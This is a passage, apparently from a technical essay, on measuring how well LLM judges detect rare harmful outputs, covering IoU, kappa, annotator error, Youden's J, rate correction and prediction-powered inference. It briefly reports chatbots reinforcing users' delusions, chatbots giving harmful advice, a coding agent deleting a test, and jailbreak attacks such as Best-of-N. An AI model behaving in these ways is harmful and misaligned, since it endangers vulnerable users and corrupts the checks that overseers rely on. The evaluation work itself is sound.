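Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. An annotator flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless outputs, which adds 99 false flags. About half of the annotator's 199 flags are mistakes. A perfect judge flags only the 100 harmful outputs, so its IoU against this annotator is 100/199, or about 0.50.

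A second, equally careful annotator also wrongly flags 99 outputs. If the errors are independent, the two annotators share only about one. They flag 101 outputs in common and 297 in total, so their IoU is 0.34, even though they agree on 98% of outputs and neither misses a harmful one.

| Prevalence | Harmful outputs | One annotator's false flags | IoU, perfect judge and annotator | IoU, two annotators |
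|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

An annotator's false flags lower IoU just as a judge's do, but missed harmful outputs matter much less. If an annotator missed 1% of harmful outputs and never flagged a harmless one, a perfect judge would have an IoU of 0.99 at any prevalence.

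Measured sensitivity (recall) also falls. The perfect judge appears to catch only half of the harm, because the annotator's false flags count as harm it missed. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that recall is independent of prevalence only when the reference labels are perfect. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern in medicine, where errors in the reference test distort measured sensitivity more when the disease is less common.

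These errors are especially damaging in a stratified sample. In the earlier example, people found four harmful outputs among 800 that the judge had passed, and those four represented 495 missed harms. An annotator who wrongly flags one harmless output in 200 would, on average, flag four of the 800 even if the judge had missed nothing. The judge's true IoU would then be 0.60, but the estimate would be 0.40.

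False flags take little work to check because there are few positives to reread. In the example with 10,000 outputs, a second annotator could reread the first one's 199 positives and would repeat only about one of the 99 mistakes. The perfect judge's IoU would then rise from 0.50 to 0.99. The second annotator should see these outputs mixed with unflagged ones, and without the judge's labels, so that they don't expect every output to be harmful.

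### Comparing the judge with people

A judge can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on the judge's score, though evaluators often treat it as one. In the example, the perfect judge scores 0.50 against either annotator, while the annotators score 0.34 against each other. Even a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would score 0.36 if its errors were independent of the annotators'. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement statistics, also rejects human agreement as an upper bound, citing studies in which models were at least as reliable as people.

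*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the level of agreement between its human raters "caps everything". The two raters, one of them a professional annotation team, had a kappa of only 0.17. Yet every model in the study agreed with the expert rater slightly more than the two raters agreed with each other, so 0.17 did not cap the score. The paper's argument that such unreliable labels can't validate any judge is stronger. It proposes using fewer categories, defining them by conditions that people can check, and requiring a minimum level of human agreement before scoring a judge.

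A human baseline is useful only if it is calculated on the same items and with the same statistic as the judge's score. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between its judge and an expert on 320 responses, and 0.54 between two experts on 100 of those responses. It concludes that much of the difficulty lies in the task rather than the judge. That may be true, but the 100 responses could have been easier or harder than the other 220. Recalculating the judge's kappa on the same 100 would have made the two figures comparable without any new labels.

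Huang and colleagues did use the same items in a second study of their chatbot benchmark, with 20 responses for each of nine rules. Overall, kappa was 0.73 between people and 0.65 between people and the judge. On whether a chatbot had expressed emotions, the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other (0.84 versus 0.68). On flattery, it agreed with them much less (0.44 versus 0.76). Twenty responses per rule is too few to trust any single comparison, but the flattery result would justify checking the judge's instructions for that rule.

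Comparing the judge with a majority vote, but people with one another, also unfairly favors the judge. Suppose an AI judge is exactly as accurate as each of three annotators in the example and makes independent mistakes. Its IoU with their majority vote is 0.50, because the vote removes most of their false flags, while the IoU between any two annotators is only 0.34. A fairer test holds out one person at a time and compares both that person and the judge with the labels of the others.

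*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also held out one of three human coders at a time to see where models and people disagree. Agreement between a model and the held-out coder fell sharply on texts that people coded differently. The paper infers that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than from errors peculiar to the models. An evaluator could use the same breakdown to find the more worrying cases, where people agree with one another but the judge disagrees with them.

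### An audit of conversations about delusions

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another language model, Kimi K2, playing a trusting user. They sent each of 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies or the start of a manic episode, to both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat interface and the API.

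Two research assistants and a GPT-5 judge graded every reply for eight behaviours, four good and four bad, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. To calculate kappa, Kirgis and colleagues reduced each grade to whether the behaviour was present in that turn. Over all eight behaviours, kappa was 0.415 between the two human graders, and 0.444 and 0.408 between the judge and each human grader. Kirgis and colleagues thank seventeen undergraduates for the grading, so each human "grader" probably combines several people.

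The table lists the four behaviours with the lowest average intensity, and the one with the highest for comparison. Intensity adds up the strength of all instances in a turn, so it is only a rough guide to how rare a behaviour was. The averages weight the four combinations of model and interface equally.

| Behaviour | Average intensity per turn | Kappa, two people | Kappa, first person and judge | Kappa, second person and judge |
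|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing back on the user | 0.36 | 0.244 | 0.335 | 0.301 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.128 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| Redirecting to safer topics | 0.72 | 0.195 | 0.313 | 0.379 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.06 | 0.483 | 0.379 | 0.415 |

Harmful advice had the lowest agreement. Its kappas correspond to a chance-corrected IoU of about 0.07 between the two people and 0.11 between either person and the judge. Rarity can't fully explain this, because people agreed well on referrals to help, which were not much more intense than redirection. Referrals are easy to recognise because the chatbot names a hotline or suggests seeing a doctor. Harmful advice overlapped with other labels, and when one grader marked it, the other often marked the same passage as reinforcing a delusion. Kirgis and colleagues think more training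 and fewer overlapping behaviours would have raised agreement.

For each of the four less intense behaviours, the judge agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. A judge that makes fewer random mistakes than a person would be expected to produce this pattern, but so could a judge misled by the same phrases as the people. Agreement figures alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The grading was still good enough for the audit's main comparisons between models, because their results were the same whichever grader supplied the scores.

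### Mistakes that people and the judge share

A majority vote works well against independent mistakes. With three annotators who each wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs, the majority wrongly flags only about three of the 9,900, and a perfect judge scores 0.97. But if 50 harmless outputs look harmful enough to fool all three annotators, the majority flags all 50 and a perfect judge scores only 0.67. Adding more annotators with the same training would not help.

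Stricter labeling rules remove more false flags but also miss more harmful outputs. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which tests a judge that looks for errors in hypotheses, counts an error only if two experts independently flag it. If two annotators each caught 80% of harmful outputs independently, this rule would keep only 64% of them, and a perfect judge could reach an IoU no higher than about 0.64. A majority vote of three such annotators would keep 90%.

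A poor judge can also look good if it makes the same mistakes as the human labels. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* explains that the apparent true positives include every case that the test and the reference both wrongly call positive. Foody works through an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The classifier is right about 80% of each class and the reference labels about 90%. The classifier's counts give an IoU of 0.29 against perfect labels. Against the faulty labels, they give 0.26 if the errors are independent and 0.63 if the classifier repeats every mistake in the reference.

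According to a theorem in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), if a model is usually right on the items people got wrong, its raw agreement with human labels can't exceed its true accuracy. This doesn't hold for IoU. Suppose a judge catches all 100 harmful outputs in the earlier example, repeats 39 of the annotator's 99 false flags and adds 100 false flags of its own. It is right on 60 of the annotator's 99 mistakes, so it meets the theorem's condition. Its true IoU is 100/239, or 0.42, but its IoU against the annotator's labels is higher, at 139/299, or 0.46.

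People are more likely to share a judge's mistakes if they see its labels first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the majority vote of annotators working unaided, and 0.79 against the majority vote of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The rarest theme in the unaided labels went from 4 quotations to 19 in the assisted ones. These annotators were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, but *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar shift among experts, whose labels went from 43.9% to 71.5% similarity with a model's.

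In some safety benchmarks, model predictions influenced the human labels. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one annotator sorted conversations with AI companions into nine categories, eight of them unsafe. These labels agreed with models' predictions at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while consulting those predictions, and the revised labels became the ground truth. Judges similar to those models will probably score too high on this benchmark.

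### Reviewing the disagreements

Adjudication means having someone re-examine and settle disputed labels. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this for 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Three people and three language models applied the same long written definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. In 30% of conversations, the people did not all agree on whether the user intended to commit non-violent crime, compared with 8% for the models.

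Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed about intent, and found that the annotators made two systematic mistakes. Annotators often chose a single best category, such as financial harm, when they should have judged each category separately, so they missed cases of non-violent crime. They also flagged content that merely looked harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target, even though the written rules excluded such content. Most annotators made the same mistake in these cases, so a majority vote could not remove it.

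The review is good evidence that annotators departed from the rules, but weaker evidence that the models were right. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and they judged correctness by definitions that their company wrote with help from AI. They don't say how many of the 91 cases each kind of mistake explains. They also examined only disagreements, so any mistake made by both majorities went unnoticed.

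Reviewing only disagreements can raise a judge's score well above its true value. Suppose a judge catches all 100 harmful outputs and raises 99 false alarms, about half of them on outputs that the annotator also wrongly flagged. Its true IoU is 0.50, and its IoU against the annotator is 0.60. If a flawless reviewer then corrects the annotator's labels wherever the two disagree, the annotator's other false flags disappear but the shared ones remain, and IoU rises to 0.75. To avoid this, the reviewer also needs to check the outputs that both flagged (only about 150 here) and a random sample of those that neither flagged.

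The reviewer should not know who gave which label. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used blinded reviewers to check the benchmark labels that either of two AI judges disagreed with. On one difficult benchmark, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and with JEV, a much cheaper judge, on one. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias, annotators revisited only the items where they had disagreed with the judge. They saw its label and reasons first, and accepted many of its labels. The study sensibly used the annotators' original, independent labels for its main agreement scores.

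### Accuracy or agreement

Berlin and Swanda assume that a sufficiently detailed rule gives each output one correct label, so a person who chooses a different label has made an error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that many outputs have no single correct label. They distinguish careless mistakes from real differences in how people read an output, and from the arbitrary choice a person makes when "yes" and "no" both seem reasonable but the form allows only one. They recommend letting people select every answer they find reasonable. When they tested five language models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation methods picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach picked. Their approach also defined good performance, so this result won't persuade someone who believes each comment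 has one right label.

If the human labels count as truth, the evaluator should measure the AI judge's accuracy by reporting sensitivity, false positive rate and precision, and should work on correcting the labels. If the labels are one fallible judgment among several, it makes more sense to use IoU or Dice to measure agreement between the judge and the labels, since neither metric requires deciding who is right, and to report how well people agree with each other alongside it.

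The choice depends partly on the behaviour. Anyone can check a coding agent's record to see whether it deleted a test, so two people who disagree about it can't both be right. But there may be no right answer to whether a chatbot's praise was excessive. Even Berlin and Swanda found that most of the remaining disagreements they sampled between their strongest models were ambiguous, with each model relying on a different passage of the same rules.

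For rare harms, it seems better to compare the judge with the correct labels than with one annotator's labels, wherever the facts settle which labels are correct. An evaluator usually wants to know how much real harm the judge misses, and agreement with a single annotator is a poor measure of that when half of the annotator's flags may be mistakes. If people still disagree about some outputs after careful rereading, IoU can be calculated twice, once counting those outputs as harmful and once as harmless. Suppose 100 outputs are clearly harmful and 60 are disputed, and a judge flags 90 of the clear cases, all 60 disputed ones and ten harmless outputs. Its IoU is 0.88 if the disputed outputs count as harmful and 0.53 if they don't.

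## Choosing between judges and estimating how often harm occurs

Evaluators use judges for two main jobs. One is to measure how often a model misbehaves, usually to compare it with another model. The other is to find harmful outputs so that someone can act on them. A judge can do one job well and the other badly, so the choice between judges should depend on the job.

### What a judge does to a harm rate

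If a share x of a model's outputs is harmful, a judge with sensitivity s and false positive rate f measures a harm rate of

y = s·x + f·(1 − x) = f + (s − f)·x.

If a judge has sensitivity s and false positive rate f, a model that never produces harmful outputs gets a measured harm rate of f. Each percentage point of real harm adds s − f points, a quantity called Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5%, J is 0.85. If two models have true rates of 10% and 20%, their measured rates are 13.5% and 22%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. A judge with a J of zero would give every model the same measured rate, and one with a negative J would reverse their ranking.

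In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use this equation to argue for choosing judges by J. They recommend reporting it as balanced accuracy, (J + 1) / 2, which ranks judges in the same order. They want a score that does not depend on how common harm is in the validation set, stays the same if the two labels are swapped, and gives both classes equal importance. F1 and IoU meet none of these three criteria.

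A simulation of 100,000 choices between judges tested the recommendation. Each scenario had three judges and five models, with true harm rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose measured rates put the most pairs of models in the right order. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified that judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1. The paper's main text reports 200 outputs per model and 800 validation labels, but its appendix reports 2,000 of each for the same results.

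The margin over F1 depends heavily on which judges the simulation included. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance. Seven scenarios in eight would contain at least one such judge. F1 can rank these judges above better ones because a judge can raise its F1 by flagging almost everything. On a validation set with 25% harm, flagging every output gives an F1 of 0.40, while a judge that catches 30% of the harm and wrongly flags 10% of the rest gets 0.375. An evaluator choosing between two reasonable judges would rarely face that problem.

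The simulation also provides little evidence about rare harm. Collot and colleagues did vary the prevalence of harm in the validation set, down to 0.5%, and balanced accuracy still performed well. But the models' harm rates were still spread evenly between 1% and 50%, so false alarms seldom far outnumbered real cases in the rates the judges had to measure.

### Two judges that change places

One of Collot and colleagues' examples compares two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 are policy violations. IoU is added here.

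| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| IoU | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Judge A has a higher J than Judge B but a lower IoU. Collot and colleagues conclude that choosing by balanced accuracy gives the better judge, while choosing by F1 gives the wrong one.

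Which judge has the higher IoU depends on how common violations are in the validation set. If the error rates stay the same and half of the outputs are violations, Judge A's IoU is 0.66 and Judge B's is 0.53. Judge B scores higher when prevalence is below about 11.5%. At 1%, Judge A's IoU is 0.05 and Judge B's is 0.07. A team using IoU would therefore pick Judge A on a balanced validation set but Judge B on a random sample of traffic with few violations. If the team used J, it would pick Judge A in both cases.

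That consistency is useful when the validation set has a different prevalence from the traffic, but it does not prove that Judge A is better for comparing models on rare harm. An evaluator can tell two models apart only if the difference between their measured rates is large relative to random variation. J determines the size of that difference, but false alarms add to the variation.

Another example from the same paper shows the effect at a prevalence of 20%. One judge has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 2.5%, while a second has a sensitivity of 0.20 and no false positives. Collot and colleagues call the second judge overly conservative and prefer the first, which has the higher J (0.225 versus 0.20). But the second judge needs fewer outputs to distinguish a model with a 20% harm rate from one with 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance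 level, an evaluator needs about 6,700 outputs from each model with the second judge and about 8,700 with the first.

For small differences, what matters is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones:

ρ² = J² × x(1 − x) / [y(1 − y)].

Detecting the same difference takes 1/ρ² times as many outputs with an imperfect judge as with a perfect one. At 8.3% prevalence, ρ² is 0.18 for both Judge A and Judge B, so they are practically tied. The next table shows ρ² alongside the IoU scores of two judges from earlier. The "sensitive judge" has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5%, while the "cautious judge" has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

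| Prevalence | Sensitive judge: IoU | Sensitive judge: ρ² | Cautious judge: IoU | Cautious judge: ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.064 |

J is 0.85 for the sensitive judge and about 0.60 for the cautious one at every prevalence. Yet at 1% prevalence, the cautious judge is much better for comparing models. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 2% takes about 6,100 outputs per model with the cautious judge and about 12,800 with the sensitive one.

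IoU ranks the judges correctly throughout this table, partly because IoU and ρ² both depend mainly on precision and recall when harm is rare (ρ² is then close to precision times recall). But IoU isn't a dependable substitute for ρ². In the example at 20% prevalence, the conservative judge needs fewer outputs despite its lower IoU (0.20 versus 0.23). An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate ρ² at the harm rates they expect.

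### When precision should decide

J is an even worse guide when people have to act on individual flags. Doswell and colleagues objected in 1990 to using it to score forecasts of rare storms. If true negatives vastly outnumber everything else, the false positive rate is close to zero for almost any forecaster, so J nearly equals sensitivity. A forecaster can then raise J by issuing more warnings.

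Each additional correct flag raises J by one divided by the number of harmful outputs, and each additional false alarm lowers it by one divided by the number of harmless outputs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 harmless outputs for each harmful one, so a judge can add 998 false alarms for every extra harmful output it catches and still improve its J. To maximize J, a judge would therefore have to flag any output with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

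The table covers 100,000 outputs at that prevalence and adds a "loose judge" with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 10%. The last column assumes that people have time to read 1,000 flagged outputs and pick them at random if more are flagged.

| | J | Caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision | Harmful outputs people find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose judge | 0.87 | 97 | 9,990 | 1.0% | 10 |
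| Sensitive judge | 0.85 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 18 |
| Cautious judge | 0.60 | 60 | 500 | 10.7% | 60 |

The loose judge has the highest J but is the least useful to these readers. They would have to read about 57 flags for each harmful output with the sensitive judge, compared with about nine with the cautious judge, and they could read all 560 of the cautious judge's flags.

If people must review every flag, it makes sense to pick the most sensitive judge whose flags they can finish reading. A team that could read 6,000 flags should switch to the sensitive judge, which would catch 90 harmful outputs instead of the cautious judge's 60. If a flag has consequences before anyone checks it, such as suspending a user's account, the choice should depend on precision. With the sensitive judge, more than 98% of those suspensions would be mistakes.

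### Correcting a measured rate

If the goal is a harm rate, an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the equation for y:

x = (y − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in s and f. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, applies it to most of its judge-based rates. The audit repeatedly resamples both the human-labelled answers and the model's responses, so its intervals also account for the uncertainty in s and f.

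When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate f changes the corrected rate a lot. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the sensitive judge flags 5.85%. With the correct error rates, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, which is 1%. If the evaluator takes f to be 4% instead of 5%, the formula gives 2.15%, and at 6% it gives slightly less than zero. An error in the sensitivity s matters far less, since using 0.80 instead of 0.90 changes the estimate only to 1.13%.

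A thousand labelled harmless outputs would be too few to estimate f precisely enough. With that many, the evaluator could estimate a false positive rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, which becomes 1.6 points after division by J. The evaluator would then report a harm rate of 1%, plus or minus 1.6 points.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues consider false positives the main threat to their measured rates of policy violations. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. They therefore tune the labeller's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. They normally report the uncorrected rate, but correct it when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. At the one-tenth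 threshold, about 90% of flags are correct.

Since measuring f takes human labels, an evaluator might do better to use those labels to estimate the harm rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a judge gives a more precise estimate, assuming unlimited judge labels and, in the simplest case, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes. At 50% prevalence, the judge must be right about 85% of the time for the corrected rate to be more precise than an estimate from the same number of randomly sampled human labels. At 1% prevalence, their formula requires about 99% accuracy on both classes. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons between chatbot answers met the condition at any prevalence, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

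### Combining judge labels with a random human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge and the human labels together without needing s or f. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge labels all of them. In its basic form,

estimate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample.

The bracket is an estimate of how far the judge's rate is off, so a biased judge does not bias the result. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

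estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic form, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so evaluators can choose the value that gives the narrowest interval.

Suppose the sensitive judge flags 5.85% of 100,000 outputs. People label 2,000 of them at random and find 22 harmful, or 1.1%, and the judge flags 6.5% of the same 2,000. The basic estimate is 5.85% + 1.1% − 6.5%, or 0.45%. This is less than half the rate people found, because the judge happened to flag a larger share of the sample than of the full set, and nearly all the outputs it flagged in the sample were harmless. The best weight for this judge at 1% prevalence is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 1.1% − 0.15 × (6.5% −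 5.85%), or 1.0%.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with the correction from s and f. They proved that, in large samples, the basic form always has a smaller variance than the correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as the basic form. In their simulations, PPI++ gave intervals 35–55% narrower than the basic form. They simulated only harm rates of 10% or more, but their variance formulas also apply to lower rates. The table applies those formulas to the sensitive judge, assuming a true harm rate of 1% and unlimited judge labels.

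| Method | Human labels for a margin of ±0.5 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1,520 |
| Correction from measured s and f | 10,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 7,400 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1,320 |

Two of the three methods that use the judge are much worse than ignoring it, and the best one saves only 13% of the labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the share saved is approximately ρ², the squared correlation in the earlier table. The sensitive judge would save 72% of the labels when half of all outputs are harmful, but only 1.5% when 0.1% are. The cautious judge would save 32% when 1% are harmful. The paper also shows that no other estimator can do better in large samples if the human-labelled outputs are chosen at random.

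Evaluators can beat that limit with a stratified sample that takes extra labels from the flagged outputs. For the sensitive judge, about 410 labels would be enough in theory, with 170 of them on flagged outputs. But people would probably find no harm among the other 240, and a sample that small can't rule out harm in 1% of unflagged outputs. Labelling 200 flagged and 600 unflagged outputs would be safer, and would still take only about half as many labels as an estimate made without a judge.

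Prediction-powered inference can give a badly wrong harm rate if the labelled outputs come from an enriched validation set. On a set where half of the outputs are harmful, people find 50% harm and the sensitive judge flags 47.5%. The basic form would add the 2.5-point difference to the judge's 5.85% and give a harm rate of 8.35%, when the true rate is 1%. The correction from s and f would still give 1%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction, despite its wider intervals, because it allows prevalence to differ between the validation set and the traffic, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both.

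### When the judge treats models differently

A good J is not enough for comparing two models, because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers, where a "positive" is a correct answer instead of a harmful output. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw labels, and 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49) after correcting both models with one shared set of error rates.

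PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that did not include the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, with intervals, before using one correction for both. If J clearly differs between the models, sharing the correction is unsafe.

The correction can still mislead when a judge passes that check. Fiedler tried two judges on mathematics questions, and for both, the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

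When harms are rare, comparing J between models can miss the most important difference, which is in the judge's false positive rate. Suppose two models both misbehave 1% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5% on one model's outputs, and 0.91 and 6% on the other's. J is 0.85 for both. The measured harm rates are 5.85% and 6.85%, and correcting both with the first pair of error rates gives 1% and 2.2%. The second model appears to misbehave about twice as often as the first because the judge's false positive rate is one percentage point higher on its outputs. Evaluators who compare models on a rare harm should therefore check the false positive rate on each model separately. A judge with a very low false positive rate is also safer here, because that rate has less room to vary.

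*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges used in jailbreak research, suggests that error rates can vary a great deal. Jailbreaks are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The audit collected 6,642 human labels on four models' responses to five kinds of attack, then checked four widely used judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. Accuracy on such a subset is the same as balanced accuracy. When harmful requests were sent without disguise, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses (J = −0.10) and 58% of Gemma-27B's (J = 0.16). Changing the threshold for a flag would not have helped another judge, JailJudge, much on Llama's responses, because it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one only 48–64% of the time, depending on the attack.

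Some of that variation is chance, since each combination had about 137 responses on average and so a margin of about eight points. The way the team chose responses also made the judges look worse than they would on all responses. People labelled only responses that yet another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. They found just 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round.)

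Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses. StrongREJECT flags 1,000, of which 220 are harmful, and the other 9,000 are obvious refusals. A second judge flags 60% of the harmful responses, half of the harmless ones that StrongREJECT flagged, and none of the obvious refusals. It is barely better than chance on the 1,000 flagged responses, and about three quarters of its flags are wrong, yet its false positive rate over all 10,000 responses is only 4%. That rate depends on how many responses are obvious refusals, so the same judge will have a higher false positive rate on a model that hedges where another refuses outright.

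Some attacks make false positives more likely because they make more attempts. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, and researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a model that refused 1,000 times would still have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. To check a claim that a particular model complied, someone can also read the flagged responses.

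## Measures designed for rare events

Weather forecasters, ecologists and chemists also score predictions of rare events, and they have proposed several replacements for IoU. Most of these depend only on sensitivity and the false positive rate, so they don't change when only prevalence changes. This makes it easier to compare results across validation sets, but such a score can't show how many of a judge's flags will be wrong in real traffic.

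### The log odds ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5% flags a harmful output at odds of 9 to 1 and a harmless one at odds of 1 to 19. The odds ratio divides the first by the second, which gives 9 × 19 = 171. In general,

odds ratio = [s / (1 − s)] / [f / (1 − f)] = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN).

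Its natural logarithm is 5.14 here and would be 0 for a judge that guesses. The first form of the formula does not include prevalence, so if the judge's error rates stay the same, the score is the same at 50% prevalence as at 0.1%.

The odds ratio also stays the same when flagged and unflagged outputs are sampled at different rates. If people label ten times as many flagged outputs, TP and FP both grow tenfold and the factor cancels. In the earlier stratified example (120 hits, 80 false alarms, 4 misses and 796 true negatives), the odds ratio is 298.5 with or without weights, whereas IoU was 0.59 without weights and 0.40 with them.

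The affinity index that Mainali and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the Jaccard index is this same log odds ratio. Mainali and Slud (2025), in *CooccurrenceAffinity*, describe software that estimates it. Their model fixes the sites that one species occupies, then lets the second species settle with one probability where the first is present and another where it is absent. For a judge, those two probabilities are the sensitivity and the false positive rate. With the number of human flags m₁ and judge flags m₂ held fixed, the probability of k shared flags is proportional to

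C(m₁, k) × C(N − m₁, m₂ − k) × e^(αk),

which is the earlier formula for random dealing multiplied by e^(αk). The software looks for the α that makes the observed overlap most probable. For the judge that shared eight flags with people, with seven false alarms and two misses in 1,000 outputs, α is about 6.24. The simple formula gives 6.33.

That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty. The standard error of a log odds ratio is roughly the square root of 1/TP + 1/FP + 1/FN + 1/TN. Here it is 0.88, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.6 to 8.1. The two misses contribute about two thirds of the variance.

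If the judge had missed no harmful outputs, the formula would divide by zero and the estimate would be infinite. Mainali and Slud replace infinity with log(2N²), a cap that depends only on the sample size, N. It is 14.5 for 1,000 outputs and 19.1 for 10,000. They warn against interpreting the capped values and recommend reporting the finite end of a one-sided 95% interval. For a judge whose fifteen flags included all ten harmful outputs, that would be "at least 6.0", which is a reasonable claim to make from ten cases.

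The log odds ratio doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss harmful outputs or to flag harmless ones, so two judges that aren't equally useful can get similar scores. A judge that catches only 1.7% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 scores 5.15, almost the same as the judge that catches 90%.

### Scores for ever rarer events

The Eskdalemuir rainfall forecasts described earlier missed a larger share of events as the definition of an event became stricter. *The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008) models this fall in the hit rate s as a power of prevalence p, s ≈ κp^δ, where κ and δ are constants (this κ is not Cohen's kappa). It also assumes a fixed ratio β of warnings to events. For rare events, if the forecasts are better than random, IoU and its chance-corrected form are then both about κp^δ / (1 + β), and Cohen's kappa is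 about twice that. All three shrink to zero as events become rarer, even for a forecaster far better than chance.

They would level off above zero if the hit rate stopped falling, which is the case of constant precision and recall discussed earlier. Stephenson and colleagues say that nobody has documented this for a weather forecasting system.

Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, proposed two scores that measure how fast performance decays. The extremal dependence index is

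EDI = (log f − log s) / (log f + log s),

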